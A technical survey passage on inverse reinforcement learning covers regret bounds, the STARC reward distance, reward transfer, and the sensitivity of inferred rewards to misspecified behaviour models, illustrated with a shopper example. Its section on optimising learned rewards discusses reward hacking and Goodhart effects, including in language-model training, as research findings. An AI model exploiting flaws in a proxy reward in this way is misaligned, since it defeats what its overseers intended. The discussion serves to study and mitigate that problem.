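Another approach avoids passing an estimated policy from one step to the next. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL and Dynamic Discrete Choice Model*, train one network to represent Q directly, by minimising the sum of two losses. One is the negative log probability of the recorded actions under softmax choice, which determines the differences in Q between actions in the same state. The other applies only to rows in which the agent took the anchor action,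 whose reward g(s) is known. It is the squared Bellman error,

(g(s) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) − Q(s,a))²,

and it determines the level of Q in each state. With unlimited data, only the true Q minimises the sum in the states that the agent visits.

The difficulty is that each row contains just one next state, while the Bellman error needs an average over all possible next states. Simply inserting the observed one gives, on average,

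(Bellman error)² + γ² × variance of V(s′).

Suppose the anchor leads to state A or state B with equal probability, their values are 10 and 0, and γ is 0.9. The variance is 25, so the loss is 20.25 even when Q is exactly right. The network can reduce this loss by moving the values of A and B closer together, and the other loss does not prevent this because it depends only on differences within a state. More data of the same kind do not help. Kang notes that two independent next states from the same state and action would solve this double-sampling problem, but a fixed record of behaviour does not provide them.

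Kang and colleagues instead train a second network, ζ(s,a), to predict V(s′). Its average squared error estimates the variance of V(s′), and they subtract γ² times this error from the loss. They alternate between training the two networks. After training, ζ(s,a) also gives the expected value of V(s′), so they can compute the reward as Q(s,a) − γζ(s,a) without estimating transition probabilities. If every action has only one possible outcome, the variance is zero and the correction is unnecessary.

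Training provably converges to the right Q if the network can represent the true Q and its outputs respond to its parameters in a sufficiently varied way. The statistical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of rows. In simulated bus-engine problems, including one with a very large state space, the method matched or outperformed existing ones. It still depends on having enough anchor rows, and regularising the network can bias the answer. The 1/√N rate does not by itself give a confidence interval.

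### Precise answers to the wrong model

All these methods deal with errors in estimating what the agent does, but none corrects a wrong assumption about why the agent does it. Van der Laan and colleagues also reanalysed 731 episodes of illness among American workers in 1987, who decided each day whether to work and whether to see a doctor. They set the reward for working without seeing a doctor to zero. With a discount factor of 0.90, the estimated reward for staying at home without seeing a doctor at the start of an illness was 0.18 (interval −0.08 to 0.43). With a discount factor of 0.99, it was 0.86 (interval 0.35 to 1.37). The intervals account for sampling error but not for uncertainty about the discount factor.

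The same data also show why it matters whether randomness in choice comes from mistakes or from reasons the observer can't see. Van der Laan and colleagues estimated that preventing doctor visits in the first three days would raise the workers' discounted reward by 0.38, with an interval from 0.31 to 0.46 at a discount factor of 0.90. This total leaves out the unseen extra rewards in the economists' version of the model. If the randomness consists of mistakes, the workers would gain from having fewer chances to make them. But if some workers went to the doctor because of a symptom missing from the records, the total should include the reward from acting on that symptom. Removing an option can never benefit someone who chooses optimally.

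## When does an error in the reward lead to bad decisions?

People usually infer a reward in order to plan with it. The harm from an error is then the regret, which is the true reward lost by acting on the inferred reward instead of the true one. Let J(π) be the expected discounted true reward of a policy π. If π* is the best policy under the true reward r, and π̂ is the best policy under the inferred reward r̂, the regret is J(π*) − J(π̂).

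The size of an error in the reward does not reliably predict regret. For the shopper, shopping is worth −1, a proper dinner 2 and toast 0, and γ is 0.9. From an empty fridge, the best policy is to alternate between shopping and dinner, which is worth 4.21. Suppose the inferred reward differs from the true one by potential shaping, with a potential of 100 for a full fridge. Shopping with an empty fridge then has a reward of −91 and dinner has a reward of 102, but alternating is still the best policy, so the regret is zero. Now suppose the inferred reward is correct except that toast is worth 0.43 instead of 0. Eating toast for ever then appears to be worth 4.30, slightly more than alternating, so a planner who trusts this reward will choose it, and the regret is 4.21.

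Lindner and colleagues prove an inequality that explains the difference:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ Σ (d*(s,a) − d̂(s,a)) × (r(s,a) − r̂(s,a)), summing over states and actions.

Here d*(s,a) and d̂(s,a) are the expected discounted numbers of times that π* and π̂ take action a in state s. The left side equals the sum on the right with r in place of r − r̂. Subtracting r̂ from r cannot decrease the sum, because π̂ does at least as well as π* under r̂.

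An error therefore matters only where the two policies behave differently. The planner who never shops eats toast a discounted total of 10 times and the best policy never eats any, so an error of 0.43 can cause a regret of up to 4.3. With shaping, the errors sum to zero.

Errors in the reward for places that are hard to reach also do little harm. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a person who prefers treasure to a carrot but recommends the path to the carrot, because the treasure is too hard to reach. An observer who undervalues the treasure will still give good advice, though that may change if someone builds an easier path to it.

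### A distance that tracks regret

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), short for "standardised reward comparison", defines a family of reward distances that harmless differences don't affect. The calculation has three steps.

The first step removes shaping. Choose any fixed policy, compute its value function V under the reward, and replace each r(s,a) with

r(s,a) − V(s) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′).

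Rewards that differ only by shaping all give the same result. If the shopper's policy is to choose by tossing a coin, the rewards for shopping and staying in become −0.05 and 0.05 when the fridge is empty, and −1.05 and 1.05 when it is full. The version with rewards of −91 and 102 gives the same four numbers.

The second step removes scale by dividing the result by its size, for example the square root of the sum of squares, which is 1.49 here. The third step measures the distance between the two standardised rewards. Half the straight-line distance is 0 when the two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) puts unrelated rewards near 0.5 on this scale, but perpendicular vectors of length 1 are √2 apart, so the figure should be √2/2, or about 0.71.

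Skalse and colleagues prove that this distance limits regret. Suppose a planner switches from one policy to another that the inferred reward rates at least as highly. The true reward lost is at most

U × (true value of the best policy − true value of the worst policy) × distance,

where U is a constant that depends on the environment. They also prove a lower bound of the same form with a smaller constant: for any two rewards, some switch of this kind loses at least that much. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case regret, and any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

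The constant U can matter a good deal. The error of 0.43 about toast produces a distance of only 0.13. When the fridge starts empty, the true value of policies ranges from −10 to 4.21, so the regret of 4.21 is 30% of the range. That is about 2.3 times the distance, so U must be at least 2.3.

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for each of two earlier measures, EPIC and DARD. When they estimated the distance from samples in a simulated robot-arm task, they got 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 2, between the true reward and a shaped copy of it. The correct distance was zero, but the estimates still put the rewards they tested in the expected order. Computing the distance also requires the true reward, so it is mainly useful for proving theorems and for testing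 methods on problems with known answers.

### Planning where the agent was observed

A planner can use any reward that fits the observed behaviour if the environment and discount factor stay the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that, under softmax choice, even the log policy, used as a reward, ranks policies correctly in that setting. Its STARC distance from the true reward is therefore zero.

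Planning with the log policy as the reward can do better than copying the agent. Starting from an empty fridge, the shopper's own behaviour, which includes some wavering, is worth 2.19. The policy that maximises the log-policy reward always takes the better action and is worth the full 4.21. This is an improvement only if the shopper wavers by mistake, rather than for reasons missing from the record.

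A slightly larger error in the estimated policy can abruptly change these decisions. Suppose the observer knows how the shopper behaves with a full fridge but has seen only 20 evenings with an empty one. On average, the shopper goes out on about 11 of those evenings. If the observer sees 9 trips, the best plan under the estimated log policy is still to alternate, and the regret is zero. If the observer sees 8, the best plan is never to shop, and the regret is 4.21. About one record in eight will show 8 or fewer trips.

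### Planning somewhere else

Shaping terms cancel only under the transitions and discount factor used to construct them, so rewards that fitted the old behaviour equally well can make opposite actions optimal in a new environment. The next table shows the best action on an evening with an empty fridge under several rewards that fit the shopper's behaviour perfectly. When the fridge is broken, food spoils before the next evening.

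| Reward | Working fridge, γ = 0.9 | Broken fridge, γ = 0.9 | Working fridge, γ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | shop | stay in | stay in |
| Log policy | shop | shop | shop |
| Staying in is worth 0 | shop | shop | shop |
| Shopping is worth 0 | shop | stay in | stay in |
| The two actions average 0 in each state | shop | stay in | shop |

If staying in is the anchor, the inferred reward for shopping with an empty fridge is 0.80, which is the true reward of −1 plus 1.8, the discounted value of the next evening's dinner. While the fridge works, it makes no difference whether the planner counts the dinner when the shopper buys the food or eats it. Once the fridge breaks, there is no dinner, but the inferred reward still includes it, so the planner sends the shopper out every evening, with a regret of 10.

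*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) compares ways of choosing a policy for a new environment when no further information is available. Many methods pick one of the rewards that fit the observed behaviour, with no guarantee that it is the right one. A cautious planner can instead minimise the largest regret across all the rewards that fit. This requires a limit on the size of the rewards, since otherwise the largest regret is infinite for every policy. The calculation is also generally hard.

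Lazzati and Metelli prefer to minimise the average regret over the rewards that fit the observed behaviour. Because the value of a policy is linear in the reward, the policy with the lowest average regret is the best policy for the average reward. The average depends on how the planner weights the rewards, and giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 makes some expert policies more likely than others before any behaviour is observed. Lazzati and Metelli construct weights that avoid this and derive a formula for the resulting average reward. The planner still chooses the weights, which contain no information about the agent.

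Even with the right normalisation, estimation error carries over into the new environment. The usual procedure infers the reward first and then plans with it as if it were exact. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that any error left in the equations for the old environment then has a first-order effect on the values in the new one. Solving the equations for both environments together cancels that effect, although sampling error in the transitions remains. The joint method also needs records from the old environment that cover the states and actions the best policy will visit in the new one. It uses the same normalisation, so if the anchor were wrong, the shopper would still go out to fill a broken fridge.

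### Observing the agent in several environments

Watching the shopper with a broken fridge would settle the matter. The shopper goes out on 27% of those evenings, so the log odds of shopping are −1. Both actions now lead to an empty fridge, so this is the difference between their immediate rewards. For a reward shaped with potential Φ, the corresponding difference is

−1 − 0.9 × (Φ(full) − Φ(empty)).

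It equals −1 only if the two potentials are the same. The reward is then known up to a constant.

Demonstrations take effort to collect, so it helps to choose the environments well. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who, in each round, picks an environment from a fixed list and asks an expert for demonstrations there. The paper assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert chooses actions by softmax with a known temperature.

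Their method measures how much the expert's behaviour in each environment would change if the reward changed slightly in a given direction. If the behaviour would not change at all, as with shaping, the observer learns nothing about that direction from demonstrations there. The observer first uses demonstrations from each environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. Each later round uses the environment that would reveal most about the directions that are still uncertain.

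Villin and colleagues prove that, with n rounds of m trajectories each, the worst loss across the listed environments falls in proportion to 1/(nm), up to logarithmic factors. This holds if m is not too large and the first phase takes at most half the rounds. The length of the list affects how long the first phase must last but not the rate afterwards. An environment outside the list has an additional error that more demonstrations cannot reduce. This error comes from any directions of the reward that matter in that environment but that no listed environment reveals.

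They tested the method on sets of ten random environments, each with 20 states and five actions. In some sets the environments differed from one another to a similar degree, and in others some were much more unusual than the rest. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the worst loss over 1,000 new environments. The table gives that loss multiplied by 100.

| Method | Evenly different environments | Unevenly different environments |
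|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice after a first phase | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Taking environments in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward inferred from one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Policy copied from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

Active choice helped most when some environments differed more than others. It worked best without the first phase, even though the proof requires one. In the last two rows, a reward inferred from a single environment transferred worse than a copy of the policy. This is more surprising, because the usual argument for inferring rewards is that they transfer better than policies.

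In another test, with 100 small mazes, choosing mazes actively from the start needed 20 demonstrations to match the result of taking the mazes in turn with 100. The active method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable squares are equally good.

### Optimising a learned reward

Observers usually check a learned reward r̂ on data held back from training. Skalse and colleagues point out that this test shows only that r̂ is accurate on that kind of data, while optimising r̂ changes which states and actions come up. The resulting policy π̂ favours states and actions where r̂ is high, often because r̂ overestimates the true reward there.

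Suppose the shopper can also order a takeaway, which leaves the fridge as it was and has a true reward of −5. The shopper has done this on one evening in 1,000. The inferred reward for it is +5, and the inferred rewards for everything else are correct. The mean squared error over the record is only 0.1, but the planner orders a takeaway every evening, and the regret from an empty fridge is 54. If the shopper had ordered a takeaway on one evening in 100,000, the mean squared error would be 0.001 and the regret would still be 54.

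Coverage connects the two quantities. For a single choice with no later consequences,

regret ≤ √(C* × E) + √(Ĉ × E),

where E is the mean squared error on the data. C* is the largest ratio between how often π* takes an action and how often the data include it, and Ĉ is the same ratio for π̂. A planner who always orders a takeaway has a Ĉ of 1,000, so the second term is √(1,000 × 0.1) = 10, which is the full error in that action's reward. If the data never include the action, Ĉ is infinite and the bound is useless.

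Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, use a coverage argument to derive regret bounds for rewards learned from numerical ratings. They first subtract the average reward in each situation, because an error shared by every action there cannot affect which action is chosen. Training on the difference between the ratings of two actions in the same situation removes such shared errors, while training on the ratings themselves may not. But differences can be noisier, and neither method is always better for rewards that are weighted sums of features.

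In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved that a sufficiently low expected error in the reward guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, however low, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward with that error can still lead to high regret. Similar problems remain when the objective penalises the planner for departing from a reference policy, as is common in training language models.

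A 2022 theorem by Skalse and others, restated in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), suggests that imperfect rewards are almost never completely safe. Two rewards are unhackable if no change of policy raises one and lowers the other. If the planner can choose any stochastic policy, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them rates every policy the same. So for any useful inferred reward that is not equivalent to the true one, some change of policy raises the inferred reward but lowers the true one. The theorem doesn't show how large the loss is or whether an optimiser would find such a change. If the planner has only a finite list of policies, some imperfect rewards are normally safe.

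*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that optimising an imperfect reward commonly raises the true reward at first and then lowers it, a pattern that researchers have also measured in language models. It derives a stopping rule for a planner who knows the largest possible angle between the inferred and true rewards. For the error about toast, the angle between the standardised rewards is about 15 degrees. The rule stops training just before any reward within the permitted angle would start to fall. This can waste true reward, because most of the other candidates would still be rising. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains the policy against every reward that is sufficiently correlated with the true one. Both approaches need a limit on the error, which the planner has to get from elsewhere.

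When training time is limited, an accurate reward can also be less useful than an inaccurate one. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every pair of outputs correctly can improve the true reward much more slowly than one that ranks most pairs wrongly. This happens when the accurate model gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the policy currently produces, so training changes the policy slowly.

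### Rewards that never overestimate

Underestimating the takeaway would have done no harm, since the planner would simply have avoided it. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, turn this asymmetry into a guarantee. Suppose r̂ is never higher than r for any state and action, and let Ĵ be the value of a policy under r̂. If Ĵ(π*) is within ε of J(π*), then

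J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π*) ≥ J(π*) − ε.

The first step holds because r̂ never overestimates the reward, the second because π̂ is the best policy under r̂, and the third by assumption. The regret is therefore at most ε. The inferred reward needs to be accurate only along the path of one good policy and can be far too low everywhere else. Lowering every reward by a large amount would ensure that r̂ never overestimates, but it would also make ε large.

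To obtain such a reward, Zhao and colleagues subtract a penalty from the estimate for each state and action. The penalty is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of times the action appears in the records, and is largest for actions that never appear. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes the same advantage in ordinary reinforcement learning. Choosing the action with the highest estimate is reliable only if the data cover every policy, while choosing the one with the highest lower confidence bound requires good coverage only of the policy the planner wants to match.

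For an expert who always acts optimally, Zhao and colleagues prove that the number of recorded episodes needed for accuracy ε is at most on the order of

H⁴ S C log N / ε²,

ignoring smaller terms and logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps in an episode, S is the number of states, and C measures how well the records cover the policy used to assess the reward. N measures how many different value functions the observer wants to allow for, and log N is at most about S. Apart from log N, this is similar to what ordinary reinforcement learning needs when the data contain the rewards.

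Because of this caution, the planner will pass over an excellent action that hardly appears in the records. The guarantee also covers only estimation error. Many rewards fit the expert's behaviour, and Zhao and colleagues index them by their value functions and by how bad they make the actions the expert avoids. Each estimate stays below the exact reward with the same index, but the method does not identify which index belongs to the expert.

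## Does a nearly correct model of behaviour give a nearly correct reward?

No real person follows softmax choice exactly, so the observer's behavioural model is always at least slightly wrong. How much a slight mistake in the model distorts the inferred reward depends mainly on how much the observer already knows about the reward. If the observer doesn't know only a few numbers in the reward, and each clearly affects behaviour, a nearly correct model usually gives nearly correct values for them. If the reward could be any function of state and action, a tiny mistake in the model can leave the inferred preferences badly wrong.

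Two groups have studied this question, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are optimistic that better models of people will lead to better inferred rewards. Skalse and Abate, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, warn that even a very mild mistake in the model can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

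### How a tiny quirk can ruin the inference

Hong and colleagues describe the reward by one or more parameters θ, such as the value of reaching a goal. The observer assumes a model π̃(a|s;θ), but the person really follows π*(a|s;θ). The observer picks the value θ̃ that makes the recorded actions most likely under the assumed model. The distance between the model and the person is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

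Σ π*(a|s) log(π*(a|s) / π̃(a|s)), summing over actions a,

which is zero only when the two policies agree. If the model predicts that someone will choose option A 73% of the time and they really choose it 70% of the time, the divergence is 0.0024.

The first theorem of Hong and colleagues applies when actions are continuous, like a steering angle. It shows that for any assumed model, any set of recorded actions and any limit on the divergence, there is a possible person who stays within that limit in every state and for every reward, but whose θ the observer gets badly wrong. The recorded actions are also the ones at which this person's probability density is highest.

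The paper's example has one state and one recorded action. An action is a number a between 0 and 1, with reward a^θ (1 − a)^(1−θ), so people with θ near 0 prefer low numbers and people with θ near 1 prefer high ones. The observer sees someone choose 1, assumes softmax choice, and concludes that θ is close to 1. But suppose that people with θ below 0.001 are a billion times as likely to choose an action in a tiny interval around 1 as softmax predicts. A θ near 0 then explains the choice far better, and the observer's estimate is wrong by nearly the whole range of θ.

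The quirk hardly changes how such a person behaves overall. If the interval is a trillionth wide, about 3 in 10,000 of their choices fall inside it, and the divergence from softmax choice is about 0.006. Narrowing the interval brings the divergence as close to zero as we like.

The general proof puts a narrow spike of probability around every recorded action, but only for people with one particular value of θ. That value can be as far as possible from the observer's answer, so the error is at least half the width of the range. With n recorded actions and spikes of width δ, the spikes cover a total width of at most nδ, so a small enough δ keeps the divergence within any limit. (The theorem as printed promises a squared error of more than half the largest possible squared distance. That is too much: if the observer's answer lies in the middle of a one-dimensional range, the squared error cannot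 exceed a quarter of it.)

Hong and colleagues consider this failure unlikely in practice. The spikes have to sit exactly on the actions that happen to be in the record. In the example, a person with θ near 0 would choose an action outside the spike 9,997 times out of 10,000, so a longer record of their choices would show what they want.

### A condition that limits the error

To rule out such spikes, Hong and colleagues assume that the policies are strongly log-concave in θ. With a single parameter, this means that if we plot the log probability of any action in any state against θ, the curve bends downwards everywhere, with a second derivative of −c or lower for some positive c. They then prove that

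expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence.

The average covers only the states the person visits and the person's true reward, so the model can be wrong about situations that never arise, or about people who want something else, without affecting the bound.

The proof is short when data are unlimited. Let L(θ) be the average log probability that the assumed model gives to the person's actions if their reward is θ. The observer's answer θ̃ maximises L. Since L has downward curvature of at least c, L(θ*) at the true reward θ* is below L(θ̃) by at least (c/2) × (θ̃ − θ*)². No model can give the person's actions a higher average log probability than the person's own policy does, and L(θ*) is below that maximum by exactly the average divergence. So (c/2) × (θ̃ − θ*)² is at most the average divergence, which gives the bound.

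This argument needs log-concavity only for the observer's own model. The published proof assumes it for the person's policy too, and one of its steps is doubtful. That step drops a term because, as a divergence, the term cannot be negative. But the recorded actions come from someone with the true θ, not the inferred one, so the term need not be a divergence. The paper also defines the true θ as the value that maximises the likelihood of the same records under the person's real policy, so the bound leaves out sampling error.

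Suppose θ is how much more someone likes A than B, and the assumed model is softmax choice with a temperature of 1. If the true θ is 1, the model predicts that they will choose A 73% of the time. If they really choose it 70% of the time, the observer infers that θ is 0.85. When the observer knows that θ lies between −2 and 2, c is 0.105 and the bound allows an error of 0.21, not much more than the actual error of 0.15. If θ could be anywhere between −5 and 5, c is only 0.0066 and the bound allows an error of 0.85. The curvature is low where one option is almost certain, so the bound is weakest for agents whose behaviour is nearly deterministic.

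Log-concavity fails if the agent can stop preferring an action as θ rises and then prefer it again at a still higher θ. Hong and colleagues think this is rare, since someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. But they also give a simple counterexample, a three-by-three grid in which the value of moving up from the centre is the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Moving up is the best action when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. An observer who sees the agent move up can't tell whether θ is low or high, and a small error in the model could shift the inferred θ from one range to the other.

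They also work out the divergence for two common mistakes. Let |A| be the number of actions and R the largest possible reward. If the person's discount factor is γ* and the observer assumes γ̃, the average divergence is at most

2|A|R |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)).

If the person instead has false beliefs about where actions lead, it is at most

2|A|R Δ / (1 − γ)²,

where Δ is the largest difference, for any state and action, between the believed and assumed probabilities, added up over all next states. Both bounds shrink to zero with the size of the mistake, but they are far too loose to predict its effect. If the shopper's discount factor were 0.89 and the observer assumed 0.9, the first bound would be 7.3. The actual divergence would be about 0.00001.

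### Gridworlds, a moon lander and ten people

Hong and colleagues tested whether the reward error stays small when the mistakes in the model of behaviour are more natural. They began with three gridworlds of eight by four squares, in which the agent had a 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction. A distant goal was worth 3, a closer waypoint was worth 1, and lava squares were worth nothing. Agents that entered the lava or the waypoint could not leave. The observer knew everything except the value of the goal, and considered 64 possible values between 1 and 4.

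Some of the simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping. They headed for the goal even when the waypoint was much closer and safer to reach, so a softmax observer would infer that they valued the goal very highly. Others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint. In every grid, small divergences went with small errors in the inferred value. In one grid, the reward error rose especially fast as beliefs about slipping got worse, but so did the divergence. The divergence was therefore a better guide to the reward error than the size of the false belief. Hong and colleagues calculated how often each agent would visit each square instead of sampling trajectories, so sampling error did not affect the results.

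They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines would push the craft sideways, and others had not finished learning the game.

Finally, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing a version with simpler controls. The players tended to allow too little for gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, particularly when the pad was off-centre. The researchers trained a single policy to imitate the pooled recordings. They treated this imitation as the true human policy and gave the observer, as its model, a mixture of it and a near-optimal policy. As the share of the imitation rose, both the divergence and the error in the inferred pad position fell. The result was similar when they kept the observer's model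 near-optimal and changed the share of human behaviour in the simulated player.

Using the imitation in place of the players leaves much untested. The observer's models were mixtures of two ingredients, one of which was the truth, so they lay on a straight path to it. Researchers improving a model of real people have no such path. They might correct one bias and leave another that had been cancelling it out, which would make the inferred reward worse. Fitting a single policy to ten people also hides the differences between them, and any mistakes in the imitation count as human behaviour.

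Every experiment had just one unknown number, and this matters more than the choice of game. The observer never had to consider rewards that differ by potential shaping.

Larger mistakes in the model can make the inferred reward less accurate. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that the reward inferred from irrational simulated people was much worse when the observer assumed they were softmax-rational than when it knew about their irrationality.

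### Mistakes that leave the ranking of policies right

Skalse and Abate (2023) apply a stricter test in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Let f be the observer's behavioural model, which turns each reward into a policy, and let g be the rule that people actually follow. Someone with reward r behaves according to g(r), and the observer infers some reward r̂ for which f(r̂) = g(r). The inference is robust to the difference between f and g only if, for every possible r, every r̂ that fits is close enough to r. The framework assumes unlimited data and covers only behaviour that f can explain.

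By the strictest standard, r̂ is close enough only if it ranks all policies exactly as r does. Under a softmax model of choice, r̂ meets this standard if the model's only mistake is a wrong temperature, but not if the model is wrong in any other way. Skalse and Abate prove this for two versions of the model, one with smoothed values and one in which the agent weighs actions as if all its later choices were optimal. Two rewards that depend on the state and action rank policies identically only if they differ by shaping and a positive scale. Shaping does not change a softmax agent's behaviour, so the only harmless mistake is one that acts like a change of scale, which is the same as a change of temperature. The temperature can even vary with the reward, as it would if people took more care when more was at stake.

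A weaker standard requires only that the observer infer the right optimal policies. Suppose the observer assumes the version of softmax choice in which later choices are optimal. The inferred Q is then highest for the action the person takes most often. If that action is always the best one, the observer will infer the right optimal policy, even if the frequencies of the other actions look nothing like softmax choice. The version with smoothed values is less robust to mistakes, because the action with the highest smoothed value is not always the best one. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023), a summary for a wider audience, rates the first version as robust to at least moderate mistakes and places the smoothed version between it and exact optimality.

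The assumption that people are exactly optimal usually fails the strict standard even when it is true, because an optimal agent's behaviour does not show how bad the other actions are. It fails the weaker standard whenever it is false. Suppose the observer infers r̂ from the behaviour of someone with reward r, and the two rewards have the same optimal policies. The observer inferred r̂ because an optimal agent with that reward would behave as the person did. An optimal agent with reward r would behave the same way (if both agents choose evenly between tied actions), so the person behaved optimally for r. If the weaker standard is met for every reward r, then people are optimal and the assumption is true.

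### A slightly wrong discount factor

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor, even by the weaker standard. This somewhat surprised Skalse and Abate, because researchers often choose the discount factor rather arbitrarily and it can be hard to tell afterwards which one an agent used. People may not even have a single discount factor. Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* studies agents that do not discount the future exponentially.

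Even a small error in the discount factor can cause a large error in the reward. Suppose the shopper's discount factor is 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.89. One of the rewards that then fit the behaviour perfectly is 88 for shopping with an empty fridge, −0.01 for toast, −12 for shopping with a full fridge and −98.01 for a proper dinner. This is almost the true reward, shaped with a potential of −100 for a full fridge. With a discount factor of 0.89, the large gain from shopping and the large loss at dinner nearly cancel, leaving a total that is about right. With the true discount factor of 0.9, the loss at dinner counts slightly more, so each shopping trip appears to be worth 1 less than it should. A planner who uses this reward and the true discount factor will never shop, and the regret from an empty fridge is 4.21.

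If the discount factor were off by only 0.0001, a potential of −10,000 would have the same effect. Skalse and Abate prove that the problem arises for every behavioural model in which shaping does not affect behaviour, in any environment where actions can affect what happens next. Any error in the discount factor, however small, can lead the observer to infer a reward whose STARC distance from the true one is about half the maximum or more.

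The proof holds for any discount factor the planner uses, because that factor must differ from at least one of the observer's and the agent's. If it differs from the observer's, as in the example, the rewards that fit the behaviour include some that rank policies in nearly opposite orders. If it differs from the agent's, two agents with nearly opposite rewards can behave identically. The observer then draws the same inference about both agents, and for at least one of them that inference must be at least about half the maximum distance from the true reward.

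A slightly wrong transition model causes the same problem. Suppose an agent values a coin toss at 5, and the observer thinks the coin is fair when it lands heads 51% of the time. Rewards of −495 for heads and 505 for tails fit what the observer has seen, because they average 5 for a fair coin, but they average −5 for the real one. The observer can rule out this example by assuming that rewards depend only on the state and action. However, shaping also averages the potential over next states, so a wrong transition model can still leave part of a large potential uncancelled.

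### Small changes in the policy

A model can also be slightly wrong in the sense that people always behave almost as it predicts. Skalse and Abate call g a δ-perturbation of f if, for every reward r, the policies f(r) and g(r) are within distance δ of each other. They ask when the inferred reward is then guaranteed to be within ε of the true one. The same question arises when the model is right but the observer has estimated the policy from limited data.

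They answer that the model must separate rewards, meaning that any two rewards more than ε apart must produce policies more than δ apart. To see that this is enough, suppose a person with reward r behaves according to g(r), and the observer uses the model f to infer a reward r̂ for which f(r̂) = g(r). Since g(r) is within δ of f(r), f(r̂) is too, so r and r̂ cannot be more than ε apart.

To see that the condition is necessary, suppose two rewards are more than ε apart but the model's policies for them are within δ of each other. Suppose also that people with either reward behave as the model predicts for the other, while everyone else behaves exactly as the model predicts. This behaviour is a δ-perturbation of the model, and the observer will mistake each reward for the other.

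If the distance between rewards is the STARC distance, no continuous behavioural model separates them in this way for any ε below 1 and any positive δ. The proof compares cr with −cr, where r is a reward under which some policies are better than others and c is a small positive number. The order of policies under one is the reverse of their order under the other, so the distance between the two rewards is 1 however small c is. As c shrinks, both rewards approach zero, so a continuous model must give them nearly the same policy.

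Multiplying all of the shopper's rewards by 0.01 gives a person who shops on 49.5% of evenings when the fridge is full, and also reversing their signs gives one who shops on 50.5%. Both shop on almost exactly half of the evenings when the fridge is empty. An observer would need about 35,000 full-fridge evenings to tell these two people apart reliably, and one who confuses them will recommend the worst possible policy.

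Skalse and Abate point out that their proof shows a problem only for rewards near zero, which agents are unlikely to have. This is only partly reassuring, because someone who cares a great deal but is very erratic behaves as if their reward were close to zero. If the person is indifferent, confusing the two shoppers loses 0.14 times the temperature, which hardly matters. If they have strong preferences and a high temperature, the same mistake can cause a large loss.

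Skalse and Abate prove that considering only rewards above some minimum size doesn't solve the problem either, if size means the square root of the sum of squares. The observer can add a large shaping term to both cr and −cr, which makes them large without changing either person's behaviour.

It would help to measure the reward's size after removing the shaping. Suppose the agent follows softmax choice with a known temperature, and the part of the reward that shaping cannot change has a size between two fixed positive limits. With shaping removed, different rewards always produce different policies. Because the set of possible rewards is also closed and bounded, rewards at least ε apart produce policies that differ by at least some fixed amount. A small enough perturbation is then harmless, though how small depends on the limits and the environment.

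### Why both groups can be right

The effect of assuming a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9 depends on what the observer knows about the shopper's reward. In the next table, the observer has unlimited data, and the planner uses the inferred reward with the true discount factor.

| What the observer knows | Shop, empty fridge | Stay in, empty | Shop, full fridge | Stay in, full | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
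| Everything except the value of dinner | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2.01 | 0 |
| Shopping is worth −1 in both states | −1 | −0.01 | −1 | 1.99 | 0 |
| Nothing (one reward that fits) | 88 | −0.01 | −12 | −98.01 | 4.21 |

Hong and colleagues studied problems like the one in the top row. Even if the observer assumed a discount factor of 0.8, the inferred value of dinner would be 2.11, not far from the true value of 2. Skalse and Abate studied problems like the one in the bottom row.

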